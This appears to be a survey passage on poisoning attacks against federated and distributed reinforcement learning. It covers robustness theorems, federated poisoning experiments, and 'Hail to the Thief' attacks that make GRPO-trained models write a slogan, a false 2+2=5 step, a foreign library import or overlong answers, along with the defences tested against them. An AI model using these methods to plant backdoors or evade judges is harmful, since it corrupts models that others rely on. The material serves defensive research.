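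Natural policy gradient is an older method related to those that train language models. In each round, the learner runs episodes with its current policy and records from each one a state $s$, an action $a$ and the total reward that followed. It then fits a linear formula, $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, that predicts this total from a fixed list of features $\phi$. It adds $\eta w$ to the policy's parameters, which makes actions with a higher predicted reward more likely.

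If every false reward lies between 0 and 1, a false episode can pull the fit only so far. A corrupted share $f$ then adds an amount of order $f$ to the mean squared error of the predictions. The lost reward depends on the square root of that error, so it is of order $\sqrt f$. In full, given enough data,

$$V^*-V\le\tilde O\Big(W\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,\kappa\,f\,H^3}\Big)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, $W$ limits the length of $w$, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions. The factor $\kappa$ measures how badly the starting points of training cover the situations that the best policy gets into, and it can be as low as 1.

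The method contains no defence and doesn't require $f$ to be known. The bound averages $\sqrt{f_t}$ over the rounds, where $f_t$ is the corrupted share in round $t$. This average is highest when the attacker spreads its episodes evenly, so the attacker gains nothing in this bound by saving its budget for a few rounds.

### Filtering out extreme episodes

Without a limit on rewards, one false episode can pull the fit as far as the attacker likes. Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) therefore replaces the ordinary fit with one that discards outliers, using an existing filter called SEVER:

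1. Fit the formula to all remaining episodes.
2. For each episode, compute the gradient of its squared prediction error, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these differences vary most.
4. Give each episode a score, the square of its difference along that direction.
5. If the average score is below a threshold, stop. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, discard every episode at or above it, and start again.

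Suppose 99 episodes have scores below 1 and one has a score of 100. The cutoff is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so the filter always removes the extreme episode and removes each of the others with a probability below 1%. In general, an episode's chance of removal is proportional to its score. On average, the filter provably removes at least as many corrupted episodes as honest ones, so it rarely discards much good data.

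Some false episodes stay under the threshold and can add an amount of order $\sqrt f$ to the squared error, compared with $f$ in the bounded case. Taking the square root gives an error of order $f^{1/4}$. If the corrupted share of a round exceeds some fixed constant, the proof assumes the filter fails in that round.

### Flipped rewards in simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested a neural-network version of FPG on six MuJoCo tasks, in which a simulated body learns to move. They compared it with TRPO, a standard method closely related to natural policy gradient. The attacker controlled 1% of episodes and, in those, reversed the sign of every reward and multiplied it by a factor $\delta$. For each method, the attacker tried seven values of $\delta$ from 1 to 64 and kept the most damaging one. They ran every experiment with three random seeds.

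When attacked with $\delta = 64$, TRPO failed completely on all six tasks. FPG did as well under attack as TRPO did without an attack. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid body, TRPO still learned normally when $\delta$ was 1, 2 or 4, as one would expect from the theorem for bounded rewards.

A rough calculation helps explain these results. If false episodes otherwise resemble honest ones, the average learning signal is $(1-f)-f\delta$ times its normal strength. With $f = 0.01$, that is 0.98 for $\delta = 1$, 0.95 for $\delta = 4$ and 0.35 for $\delta = 64$. At $\delta = 100$ it is −0.01, so the signal has changed sign. In a separate test with $\delta = 100$, a two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to run backwards when trained with TRPO and forwards when trained with FPG.

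Unlike the version in the theorem, the tested version of FPG always removes a fixed amount of data, about $2f$ over four rounds of filtering, so whoever runs it has to know an upper bound on $f$.

### What a trainer gains by computing rewards itself

A trainer that gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1 meets the condition of the bounded-reward theorem. INTELLECT-2's length penalty widened the range of rewards, but its cap on length kept it finite. A trainer that accepts rewards from workers can get much of the same protection by rejecting values outside a fixed range, as INTELLECT-2's validators did. In the theory, this check helps more than the filter because it improves the guarantee from $f^{1/4}$ to $\sqrt f$, and it requires almost no computation.

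Honest scoring should be safer than the theorem's setting, because the theorem allows the attacker to lie about rewards within the range. If a worker chose only the beginning of a solution and the trainer completed and scored it, the recorded success rates would be accurate whatever beginnings the worker chose. In practice the worker also writes the rest, so it can pair any beginning with a successful ending.

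This makes the lower bound relevant to language models too. If estimating an answer works slightly less often than calculating it, a worker can make estimating look better than it is by submitting only the solutions in which it worked. By the construction above, a worker with 1% of the trajectories can hide a difference in success rates of about a quarter of a percentage point from any algorithm that learns only from the submitted text. The earlier yes-or-no model of GRPO gave a similar threshold of about one percentage point. The trainer could detect the deception by writing some solutions itself, but it would then be doing some of the work it wanted to hand over to the workers.

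### Guarantees when workers send gradients

In federated reinforcement learning, workers run the policy themselves and send gradients to a server. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gave the first convergence guarantee for this setting with malicious workers. Its method, FedPG-BR, tolerates any share of malicious workers below one half, even if they send arbitrary numbers.

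The method makes the strict assumption that the gradient from any single trajectory lies within a distance $s$ of the true gradient, so two honest gradients are at most $2s$ apart. The server looks for gradients that are within $2s$ of more than half of all the gradients, picks a central one, and discards any gradient more than $2s$ from it. It first tries a smaller radius, which shrinks as workers average over more trajectories. According to Fan and colleagues, a false gradient that passes this filter is at most $3s$ from the true one. The server then takes several more steps with trajectories it generates itself.

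With $n$ workers, a share $f$ of them malicious, the number of trajectories that each worker needs is proportional to $n^{-2/3}+f^{4/3}$. This expression equals 0.42 for ten workers with three malicious, compared with 0.22 if all ten are honest and 1 for a worker on its own. Joining the group therefore still reduces the number of trajectories a worker needs, at least if the hidden constants are similar. In tests on three tasks with three malicious workers out of ten, FedPG-BR did about as well under three simple attacks as with ten honest workers. It did only slightly worse against attackers that knew the filter and aimed for the limit of what it accepts.

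A later attack, described in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025), was much more successful. It uses false gradients designed to turn the combined update as far as possible from its original direction. With 9 of the 30 workers malicious, it reduced FedPG-BR's reward on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, from 500 to 101.4. When the attacker knew only its own workers' gradients, the reward was 242.6.

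This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that training gets close to a stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves the expected reward. Such a point can be far from the best policy. The guarantee is also weak at this scale. With 30 workers, 30% of them malicious, and 16 trajectories per worker, the malicious workers' term in the bound on the squared gradient length is already about $26s^2$.

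Fang and colleagues propose splitting the workers into groups that each train a separate policy, and letting the policies vote on every action. With five groups, this restored the full reward of 500. They prove that the vote stays the same if the number of malicious workers is at most about half the winning margin. Even when all five policies agree, this guarantee covers only two malicious workers, and the experiment had nine. The robust averaging within each group probably explains much of the recovery.

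The methods above need a server that everyone trusts. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) removes that server. Workers exchange gradients directly, combine them with a robust average, and then run an agreement procedure. Each round of messages in this procedure at least halves the differences between honest workers' parameters. Without the server, the tolerated share of corrupted workers falls from one half to one quarter. The paper also replaces the strict limit on every gradient with a standard assumption that limits only the average squared error.

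Their experiments happen to compare corrupted trajectories with fabricated gradients. Three of 13 workers were malicious, and the others used plain averaging. On CartPole, malicious workers that took random actions and reported the resulting gradients barely slowed training, while those that sent large random vectors or cancelled out the honest gradients were highly effective. On the harder LunarLander task, random actions alone made plain averaging fail. Random actions are a crude attack, so a worker that chose its actions carefully might do more damage on CartPole too.

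The newest of these results has a guarantee that improves with more data. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, studied workers that estimate a table with the long-term reward of every action in every state. If each of $n$ workers collects $T$ samples, the error is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}+\frac{f}{\sqrt T}$$

apart from logarithms and factors for the horizon and for rarely visited states. With 100 times as much data per worker, the damage from malicious workers falls to a tenth. For the attacker of Zhang and colleagues, it never falls below order $f$.

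The difference comes from what the attacker controls. Maity and Mitra assume that certain workers are malicious and the rest are entirely honest. As honest workers average over more samples, their reports move closer together, and the server trims any false report that isn't close to them. In the other model, the attacker can corrupt a few episodes anywhere, so the server has no wholly honest workers to compare with.

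| Method | Workers send | Malicious share tolerated | Trusted server | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPG-BR (Fan and colleagues) | Gradients | Below 1/2 | Yes | Near a stationary point |
| Central version (Jordan and colleagues) | Gradients | Below 1/2 | Yes | Near a stationary point |
| Version without a server (Jordan and colleagues) | Gradients and parameters | Below 1/4 | No | Near a stationary point for most workers |
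| Robust Q-learning (Maity and Mitra) | Tables of estimates | Below 1/2 | Yes | Close to the best values, with an error that shrinks with more data |

A trainer that receives trajectories could use the same defences, because it can compute each worker's gradient from the worker's text. It would have to track which worker sent each trajectory and give workers similar prompts, since the gradient methods assume that all workers face the same task. But Maity and Mitra proved that an error of order $f/\sqrt T$ is unavoidable even if the server sees every sample. In their proof the malicious workers lie about their rewards, so the result doesn't apply directly to a trainer that computes the rewards itself.

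### How far the theory carries over to language models

Zhang and colleagues assume that a linear formula with fixed features gives the exact long-term reward of every action under every policy. A language model learns its features, which change during training. GRPO doesn't fit such a formula either, since it compares trajectories within a group.

Even if the assumptions held, the guarantee would be too loose to be useful at this scale. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a horizon of 1,000 tokens, $f = 0.01$ and the most favourable values, $\kappa = W = 1$, the bounded-reward theorem limits the lost reward to about 700,000, ignoring hidden constants. A model can lose at most 1 on a problem, and the bound drops below that only if the attacker controls fewer than one in 50 trillion trajectories. If the starting points of training don't cover the important situations, Zhang and colleagues can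 guarantee only an even weaker bound, of order $d^2f^{1/7}$ for $d$ features.

Bounding rewards may still limit the harm from poisoning when the theorem's assumptions fail. The MuJoCo tasks broke those assumptions too, and small false rewards still did little harm there, while large ones ruined training. It seems reasonable to expect something similar for language models, though results from robots learning to walk are weak evidence about models that write text.

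A more serious limitation is that all of these guarantees concern only reward. A policy that loses at most one percentage point of success could still have a habit that lowers success by ten points in a tenth of its answers, or a habit that appears in every answer without lowering success at all. A policy could therefore meet even a perfect guarantee and still produce the slogan from the earlier examples, and a model that has learned the slogan can also be at a stationary point. A perfect table of long-term rewards doesn't help either, because two equally rewarded actions have the same value in it, so it can't be used to choose between them.

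Filters that look for unusual rewards probably also miss false episodes whose rewards are close to normal. In the MuJoCo tests, FPG caught fewer of the false episodes when their rewards were less extreme.

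## Experiments that run both attacks in one federated system

The guarantees in the previous section limit the worst possible damage, but real attacks may do much less. Several federated learning studies have run data poisoning and model poisoning against the same model, clients and defences. The data poisoners in these studies are the closest match to a worker that sends only trajectories.

A model poisoner is in principle stronger than a data poisoner, because it can send any update that training on bad data would produce and many that such training would not. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) points out that model poisoning includes data poisoning as a special case. The experiments can only show how much stronger the model poisoner is.

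### How many clients each attacker can reach

Shejwalkar and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, with phone apps such as Google's keyboard in mind. Their model-poisoning attacker has to break into a phone's software, and can then also see the current model whenever the server picks that phone. Their data-poisoning attacker only changes the examples on the phone.

Breaking into phones is harder than feeding them bad examples, so they assume that a data poisoner could realistically control up to 0.1% of clients and a model poisoner up to 0.01%. For an app with a billion installations, that is a million phones for the data poisoner and 100,000 for the model poisoner. They estimate $25 per phone, so buying 100,000 would cost $2.5 million, not counting any work on the software. Many earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled 25% of clients, which would be 250 million phones.

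They tested three tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Picked per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Recognize handwritten letters and digits | 34,000 | 50 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sort photos into ten classes | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Purchase | Sort shopping records into 100 classes | 5,000 | 25 | 500 |

The server used plain averaging, norm bounding, MultiKrum or trimmed mean. For each parameter, trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values that clients sent and averages the rest.

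The data poisoner gave its examples wrong labels. It pooled the data from all its clients and added noisy copies, so each malicious client could train on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples. The model poisoner trained the shared model to do worse, then scaled the resulting update to get past the server's defence. When the server used plain averaging, which has no defence, the model poisoner could multiply the update by as much as $10^{20}$.

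### Results under plain averaging

The table shows the highest accuracy the shared model reached. The last column uses these figures to compare the two attacks, dividing each one's loss of accuracy by its share of clients.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients | Damage per client, model against data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% | 50 times |
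| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 25 times |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% | 900 times |

On the two image tasks, one model-poisoning client did as much damage as 25 to 50 data-poisoning clients. The ratio for Purchase means little, because it depends on a loss of only 0.1 percentage points.

Even the image ratios are uncertain. They use figures from the paper's introduction, but its results section reports different losses for FEMNIST, about five points from data poisoning and about two from model poisoning, at the same shares of clients. The ratio would then be only 4. The shares are also hard to interpret for the smaller federations, because 0.01% is a tenth of a client in CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 clients, and half a client in Purchase, which has 5,000.

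The choice of measure probably matters more. Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the best accuracy reached at any point in training. They note that under plain averaging, a model poisoner stops all further learning the first time the server picks it. The recorded accuracy may therefore be roughly what the model had reached before that round.

If exactly 0.01% of FEMNIST clients are malicious, at least one of them takes part in about 0.5% of rounds. The first attack comes after about 200 rounds on average, and the chance of at least one attack within 500 rounds is 92%. An operator that used the final model would usually get a ruined one. An operator that saved and tested earlier versions could return to a good one, but would have to exclude the attacker before continuing training. The gap between the attackers is probably much larger than the table suggests when measured by the final model.

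Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is far more robust in practice than earlier work had claimed. That conclusion depends on the server rarely picking a malicious client. A network of 100 workers that all contribute to every step wouldn't have this protection, and an attacker could join with its own machine without breaking into anyone else's. So the damage per client is more relevant to such a network than the total damage at 0.01%.

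### Norm bounds and dataset caps

With norm bounding, MultiKrum or trimmed mean, the gap almost disappeared. When 1% of clients were malicious, both attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm bounding did about as well as the other two defences with much less computation, since it only measures each update, whereas MultiKrum compares every pair. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, the strongest model poisoning attacks reduced accuracy by less than five points under norm bounding and not at all under the other two.

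These losses are too small to show which attacker is stronger, but they are consistent with the earlier calculation that a norm bound removes most of what a federated attacker gains from scaling.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also propose capping the size of each client's dataset, a defence aimed only at data poisoners. An average FEMNIST client has about 20 images. With batches of ten and five passes over the data, it takes ten training steps per update. A malicious client with 20,000 images takes 10,000 steps, so it can move much further from the shared model. A large dataset therefore gives a data poisoner some of the power that a model poisoner gets from scaling its update.

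They consider 100 times the average a realistic upper limit for the size of a poisoned dataset. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, they found negligible losses even at 1,000 times the average when at most 1% of clients were malicious. This fits the introduction's two-point loss for data poisoning on FEMNIST better than the five-point loss in the results section. Under plain averaging, the effect of dataset size varied between datasets, so a cap may matter more for some tasks than others.

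In federated learning, the server can't check how much data a client has, so the client's own software has to enforce the cap. That works against a data poisoner, who by definition doesn't alter the software, but not against a model poisoner. A trainer that receives trajectories can count them and measure their length itself, but it still has to stop one person from registering as multiple workers, a problem that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the operator has already solved.

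These results may also understate what a trajectory worker could do, because the data poisoner, unlike Bouaziz and colleagues' attackers, couldn't adapt its examples during training.

### Federations of institutions

Some federations consist of up to 100 banks or hospitals, all of which take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions whose data came from customers or patients, a small share of whom supplied poisoned data. The poisoned data had no noticeable effect, even with plain averaging, whether it was spread evenly across the institutions or concentrated in a few. When it was spread evenly, honest customers outnumbered malicious ones. When it was concentrated, most institutions had no poisoned data.

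They didn't test model poisoning in this setting. They considered it impractical because an attacker would need long-term control of a professionally maintained system, or an institution would have to break its contract. These results therefore can't be used to compare the two attacks quantitatively. The reasons for ruling out model poisoning don't apply to open networks, where the operator may know nothing about a worker except its address.

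### Making the model misread one image

An attacker may need much less influence to cause one particular mistake than to lower accuracy in general. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) compared the two attacks on the narrower goal. Ten clients split the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST, which are small pictures of clothes and shoes, and all ten took part in every round. One client, the attacker, wanted the shared model to classify a certain sandal as a sneaker.

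In the model-poisoning attack, the malicious client trained its copy of the model on the wrong label and multiplied the resulting change by ten to offset the averaging. The shared model assigned the wrong class a probability of 63% in round 2, 93% in round 3 and 99% in round 4. It still learned to classify other images well.

To poison its data instead, the same client added up to 1,000 copies of the mislabelled sandal, with or without a little random noise, to its share of 6,000 images. Bhagoji and colleagues found the attack "completely ineffective". They attribute this to the server's averaging, which shrinks the malicious update. Scaling up the whole data-poisoned update didn't solve the problem, because it also magnified everything else the client had learned and made the shared model worse.

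Later surveys, including *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), still use this result as evidence that federated learning dilutes poisoned data. But the result probably doesn't apply to a trainer that pools trajectories. Bhagoji and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 50 mislabelled examples were enough to cause a mistake the attacker had chosen when one trainer had all the data.

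The difference is probably because a federated client's bad examples stop changing its copy of the model once that copy has learned the wrong label, and the server then divides the resulting change by ten. In pooled training, the bad examples keep changing the shared model until it has learned them. Pooled trajectories would work the same way, except that a worker can't attach a false label if the trainer computes the reward.

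The model poisoner didn't need to scale its update when the server took the median of the ten values for each parameter. An unscaled update gave the wrong class a probability of almost 90% in 11 of 14 rounds. A client could produce nearly the same update by training only on the mislabelled sandal, so against this defence the model poisoner seems to have had little advantage over a data poisoner that chose its whole dataset well.

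Against Krum, the model poisoner scaled its update by a factor of only two and trained it to resemble honest updates. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the attack succeeded.

### Random actions and false rewards

Fang and colleagues, whose attack on FedPG-BR appeared in the previous section, also tested a simple data attack in the same federated reinforcement learning system. The malicious workers, 30% of the total, took random actions and sent the resulting gradients. On Inverted Pendulum, another balancing task, this reduced the reward to 152.7 even with trimmed mean as a defence, compared with 1,000 for plain averaging without an attack.

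FedPG-BR resisted random actions much better. Only the attack with specially designed false gradients did substantial damage to it on all three tasks. A worker limited to trajectories would have to find actions that happened to produce such a gradient.

A worker that can also falsify rewards has more power. Ma, Etesami and Rathi, in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, tested an attacker that acts normally but changes the rewards it learns from. The changes point in the direction that most reduces its training objective, and a budget limits their total size, measured as the Euclidean distance between the true and false rewards. In each of 200 rounds, every worker takes five training steps and the server averages the workers' models.

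One attacker with a budget of 1, the reward for a single step on the balancing tasks, could damage systems of up to three or four workers, depending on the task. With a budget of 100, one attacker could damage systems of up to 100 workers. The same proportion of attackers was enough to cause damage at every system size. On CartPole, for example, one attacker among four workers had about the same effect as 25 among 100.

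Ma and colleagues' results suggest that unlimited rewards give a data poisoner something close to a scaling factor, although they didn't run a model poisoning attack for comparison. This agrees with the earlier theorems on bounded rewards. A trajectory worker can't alter rewards that the trainer computes, and if the worker reports the rewards itself, GRPO still limits the size of its advantages.

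The two groups disagree about whether false rewards are realistic. Fang and colleagues left them out as impractical in many cases. Ma and colleagues argue that anyone could buy a device, join a federation and feed its sensors false signals. Their view seems more plausible for a language-model network in which strangers run the scoring code.

Ma and colleagues also tried a defence in which the server ran every submitted policy for ten episodes and gave more weight to those with higher rewards. This helped on three tasks but failed on HalfCheetah, the most complicated one. The test was severe because one of the two workers was malicious.

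Neither study included a trainer that collects trajectories and computes the gradients itself. Both describe that arrangement as the older alternative, which federated learning replaced because sending raw experience requires too much communication or exposes private data. For large language models, sending a trajectory requires far less communication than sending the weights. The text of a 32,000-token trajectory is roughly a tenth of a megabyte, while INTELLECT-2's weights took up 62 GB.

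### Behaviour that accuracy doesn't measure

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured only lost accuracy, partly because a general loss affects every user and is harder for an attacker to achieve. Their results may therefore not apply to an attacker who teaches the model a hidden behaviour, or backdoor. They acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite the best defences of the time, even though it had little effect on overall accuracy.

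Attackers who can alter updates also have an advantage when planting hidden behaviour, since scaling their updates greatly reduced the number of malicious clients needed in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor experiments. But data poisoning also worked there with enough clients, so its small effect on accuracy in other studies is weak evidence that a system is safe from it.

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example, using language models. Clients jointly trained a model to follow instructions. Honest clients trained on ordinary requests with helpful answers, or harmful requests with refusals. Malicious clients trained on harmful requests with compliant answers, but otherwise followed the normal training procedure. The attack reduced the model's rate of safe responses by as much as 70%, and six existing defences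 restored at most four percentage points.

Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients were teaching the model nearly the same skill, answering requests directly and in detail. Their updates therefore looked alike, and defences that compare updates couldn't separate them. A trajectory worker couldn't copy this attack exactly if the trainer chose the prompts and rewarded only correct mathematics. But a correct solution that contained a slogan would be similarly hard to separate from honest solutions, because most of its gradient would come from ordinary mathematical text.

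The paper's own defence has the server fine-tune the trained model for a few steps, without trying to identify malicious clients. It uses examples of refusals and normal helpful answers, which the model can write itself. The fine-tuning restored up to 69 percentage points of safety and sometimes made the model safer than one trained without an attack. A central trainer could do the same, but only for behaviour it knows to correct. Examples of refusals probably wouldn't remove an unknown slogan or a hidden flaw in code the model writes.

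*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) widens the range of tests, running 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 combinations on two image datasets. Eight of the attacks poison the model, two poison the data, and five do both. The model attacks mostly aim to lower accuracy, while the data attacks aim to cause mistakes the attacker has chosen, so there is no common scale for comparing their strength.

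No experiment yet seems to compare a pure data poisoner with a scaling attacker on the same federated language model. The *FedGraph* tests described earlier come fairly close to showing what data poisoning could do, because their backdoors often succeeded even though the attackers barely scaled their updates. According to *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning may make such attacks easier because it usually involves few updates and each bad example can matter more.

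Direct control of the parameters still gives an attacker options that data poisoning doesn't. The LoRA attack by Dong and colleagues uses two matrices that look normal but have a harmful product. On models with up to 33 billion parameters, it produced harmful or degraded output without triggering the usual anomaly checks. A data poisoner would have to find examples that made ordinary training produce the same two matrices.

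## Experiments with crafted completions in shared GRPO training

Malicious workers in the federated experiments computed their own updates, whereas those in *Hail to the Thief* can send the honest machines only text. The honest machines score that text with their own copy of the reward rule, compute the advantages and update their own parameters. Blagoev and colleagues still got honest models to write a slogan in almost every answer.

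Two of the three researchers work at Gensyn, the company behind the peer network SAPO. Blagoev and colleagues published the final version in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### Four machines, one of them malicious

Most runs used four machines and lasted 100 iterations. In each iteration, the machines together generated 12 trajectories for each of 32 prompts, or 384 in all. They then exchanged the text, and each honest machine made one update on the whole set, using Adam with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. The malicious machine generated a quarter of the trajectories, or 96. In the vertical setting, these were all 12 trajectories for eight of the prompts, and in the horizontal setting, they were three of the 12 for every prompt.

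The experiments used two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5 solved school maths problems from GSM8k, and its coding version solved maths problems by writing short Python programs. An answer got a reward of 1 if the final result was right and 0 otherwise. Blagoev and colleagues repeated each main experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results.

The honest machines started from the same weights and trained on the same text, so they stayed identical. Each was in nearly the same position as a central trainer that receives text from outside workers. The experiments therefore test whether a trainer can protect a policy just by controlling the reward, the advantage and the update.

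### One advantage for every token

GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, so an attacker can get a slogan reinforced by putting it only in correct answers.

Suppose a group of 12 trajectories contains three malicious ones, which are all correct and include a slogan, and nine honest ones, two of which are correct. The five correct trajectories each have an advantage of 1.18, and the seven wrong ones each have −0.85. A word that occurs in all 12 gets a total push of about 5 × 1.18 − 7 × 0.85, which is zero apart from rounding. The slogan occurs only in the three malicious trajectories, so it gets 3 × 1.18, or about 3.5.

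Some reward rules also score intermediate steps. Blagoev and colleagues expect the attack to work against these rules too, because they check only particular features of a solution, not every word.

### Four behaviours and how often they took hold

The attacker tried to teach four different behaviours. It had the correct answers and, for most problems, a worked solution to start from.

| Behaviour | What the attacker submitted | Groups | Effect on honest models |
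|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | Correct solutions that begin with "All hail to the thief" | Shared | In almost 100% of answers by iteration 40 |
| False equation | Solutions in which 2 and 2 make 5, but which end in the right answer | Whole | Levelled off at about 90% |
| Foreign library | Working programs that do arithmetic through the attacker's library | Shared | Over 50% |
| Long answers | The longest correct answer out of 80 attempts per question | Whole | Length more than doubled |

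The slogan attack passed 60% within 20 iterations. Before iteration 15, the honest models often wrote the slogan with a word or two wrong. The attack also worked with the nonsense words "Gleeb Glorp Glub", which the attacker put at the start of every sentence.

The false equation is the most worrying of the four attacks for anyone who relies on honest scoring, because it made the models worse at the task. The attacker's solutions contained the error but still reached the correct answer. One gave the price of some milk as 2 × 2 = 5 dollars, then used 4 in the total. The honest models often carried the 5 through to the end and got the wrong answer. Their accuracy on questions that involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2 fell sharply. Blagoev and colleagues report lower average training rewards for the library attack and, slightly, for the slogan attack, but not for this one, so an operator who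 watched only the average reward could easily have missed it.

The 90% figure counts only equations with 5 as the result. Models sometimes wrote other wrong results, such as 2 + 2 = 3, which counted as failures.

The library attack is potentially the most dangerous in practice, since the library's owner could add harmful code after the model is in use. The success rate may understate this risk because Blagoev and colleagues counted programs that imported the library but never called it as failures. Python runs a library's code as soon as a program imports it. Other programs tried to import a function that the library didn't have, which would crash them and may explain part of the drop in reward.

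Unlike the others, this attack also normally requires the machine that scores programs to have the attacker's library installed, because a program earns a reward only if it runs. A trainer that tests programs with a fixed set of approved libraries would give programs that import the attacker's library a reward of 0, and training would then discourage the import.

The long-answer attack needs no invented text, because the attacker samples from the current model and submits the longest correct result. The attacker did nearly seven times as much work as an honest machine, which writes only 12 trajectories per question in this setting. Raising the length limit from 1,024 tokens to 1,280 or 1,536 didn't make the models' answers much longer.

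Blagoev and colleagues repeated three of the attacks with the other arrangement, shared groups. The slogan and library attacks worked about as well as before, and the long-answer attack worked much better. They couldn't repeat the false-equation attack because it requires the attacker to choose questions in which someone would naturally combine 2 and 2.

On models with 3 billion parameters, success rates exceeded 50% after 20 iterations, although most attacks took longer to work than on the smaller models. Blagoev and colleagues attribute the delays to the larger models' better answers, which reduce the advantage of the attacker's answers. The long-answer attack did much better than on the smaller models, but the library attack did not improve.

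### The attacker's share of the text

The slogan attack failed when the attacker wrote only a very small share of each group. The false-equation attack, in which the attacker wrote whole groups, lost little of its effect as the attacker's share fell. Blagoev and colleagues conclude that whole groups are easier to attack at low shares because the attacker controls everything its trajectories are compared against.

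That is probably only part of the explanation. We can use the earlier formula for a group's weight to compare the two arrangements for an attacker with 25% of the text. The attacker's three trajectories in a shared group are always correct, while half of its trajectories in a whole group are. The table gives the weight of the attacker's correct trajectories, averaged over all groups in a batch.

| Honest success rate | Shared groups | Whole groups |
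|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.43 | 0.125 |
| 40% | 0.23 | 0.125 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.125 |

When the attacker writes whole groups, its influence doesn't depend on how well the honest machines do. Writing whole groups increases that influence only once the honest machines solve most problems.

The choice of questions may matter more. Suppose that 5% of ordinary questions involve 2 and 2. The attacker writes eight of the 32 groups in an iteration, all on such questions. The honest machines write the other 24, about one of which is on such a question. The attacker therefore supplies around 87% of the training text on the only questions where the behaviour can appear, but 25% of the text overall. In the yes-or-no model from the section on single trajectories, honest scoring can't stop a behaviour at that share, even if the behaviour always ruins the answer. If the attacker's overall share fell to 5%,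 it would still supply about half of the text on these questions.

A network can prevent workers from choosing their questions, as INTELLECT-2 did with its fixed seed. A worker there could still have inserted a false equation into its completions for suitable questions, but it would have received only its ordinary share of those questions.

It is also unclear whether the slogan attack fails at low shares or is just slow. Honest training doesn't discourage a neutral slogan, so even a weak attack might succeed in a run much longer than 100 iterations. But once honest machines solve nearly every problem in a shared group, all the advantages shrink towards zero and the attacker has little influence left, so a slow attack may never succeed.

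### Withheld answers and a penalty for drifting

A network might keep the correct answers secret so that workers have to solve the problems. Blagoev and colleagues tested the slogan and long-answer attacks under this condition. The attacker generated several solutions to each problem, took the most common final answer as its guess, and built its malicious trajectory around that answer. Both attacks worked as well as before.

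Secrecy should still help on the hardest problems. If the model usually fails at a problem, its most common answer is likely to be wrong, in which case a malicious trajectory using it gets no reward. In shared groups, a correct answer to these problems would have given the attacker the most influence. An attacker with access to a stronger model could get around this limit.

In the main experiments, Blagoev and colleagues left out the penalty for drifting away from a reference model, because it requires keeping a second model in memory and other researchers had found that it doesn't improve learning. As described earlier, adding the penalty gave minimal protection.

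### Checking whether the model could have written the text

The first of two defences relies on all honest machines having the same model. During generation, the models chose each token from their 50 most likely candidates. A machine that receives a trajectory can run its own model over the text once, which takes much less compute than generating it, and reject the trajectory if any token falls outside the top 50.

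This check stopped the slogan and library attacks, because the model would rarely have generated those words where the attacker put them. It did not stop long answers, because the model itself had generated them. It also failed against the false equation, because 5 is among a small model's 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =". In a blog post about the work, Blagoev and colleagues say that the check caught roughly 20% of the trajectories with false equations.

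If the check permits 50 tokens at every position, an attacker can choose from about $10^{17}$ ten-token texts. An attacker that knew the rule could search these for a harmful phrase. Blagoev and colleagues tested only attackers that took no account of the defence, so the check's success against slogans doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker that adapts to it.

Blagoev and colleagues also suggest a much stricter version, which they didn't build. If every machine's arithmetic were exactly reproducible and the random seed were public, another machine could regenerate the text and reject any that differed. This would rule out invented text and, if the network assigned the seeds, stop an attacker from submitting the longest of 80 attempts.

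Either version requires the receiver to have the weights that generated the text. This suits a network with a central trainer, which sent those weights out, but not one like SAPO, whose peers train different models.

### A second model as judge

The other defence works with any mixture of models. Each honest machine uses a separate language model, the judge, to check whether a trajectory contains anything malicious, irrelevant or incorrect. If the judge flags a trajectory, its reward becomes 0. The main judge was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, about nine times as large as the models being trained.

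The judge completely stopped the slogan and library attacks. In their blog post, however, Blagoev and colleagues write that they couldn't get this defence to work on code because code is hard to assess. The post and the paper evidently describe different stages of the work, but the disagreement leaves some doubt about the result on code.

With the judge, the honest models learned the false equation for about 50 iterations and then unlearned it, probably because they had started writing it in their own answers. The judge gave those answers a reward of 0, so training discouraged them. Scoring only the final answer doesn't correct an error that leaves the result unchanged.

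The delay is harder to explain, since in a separate test the judge let through only 1.5% of the attacker's false equations. GRPO may have magnified the effect of the few the judge missed. If one trajectory in a group of 12 gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is 3.3.

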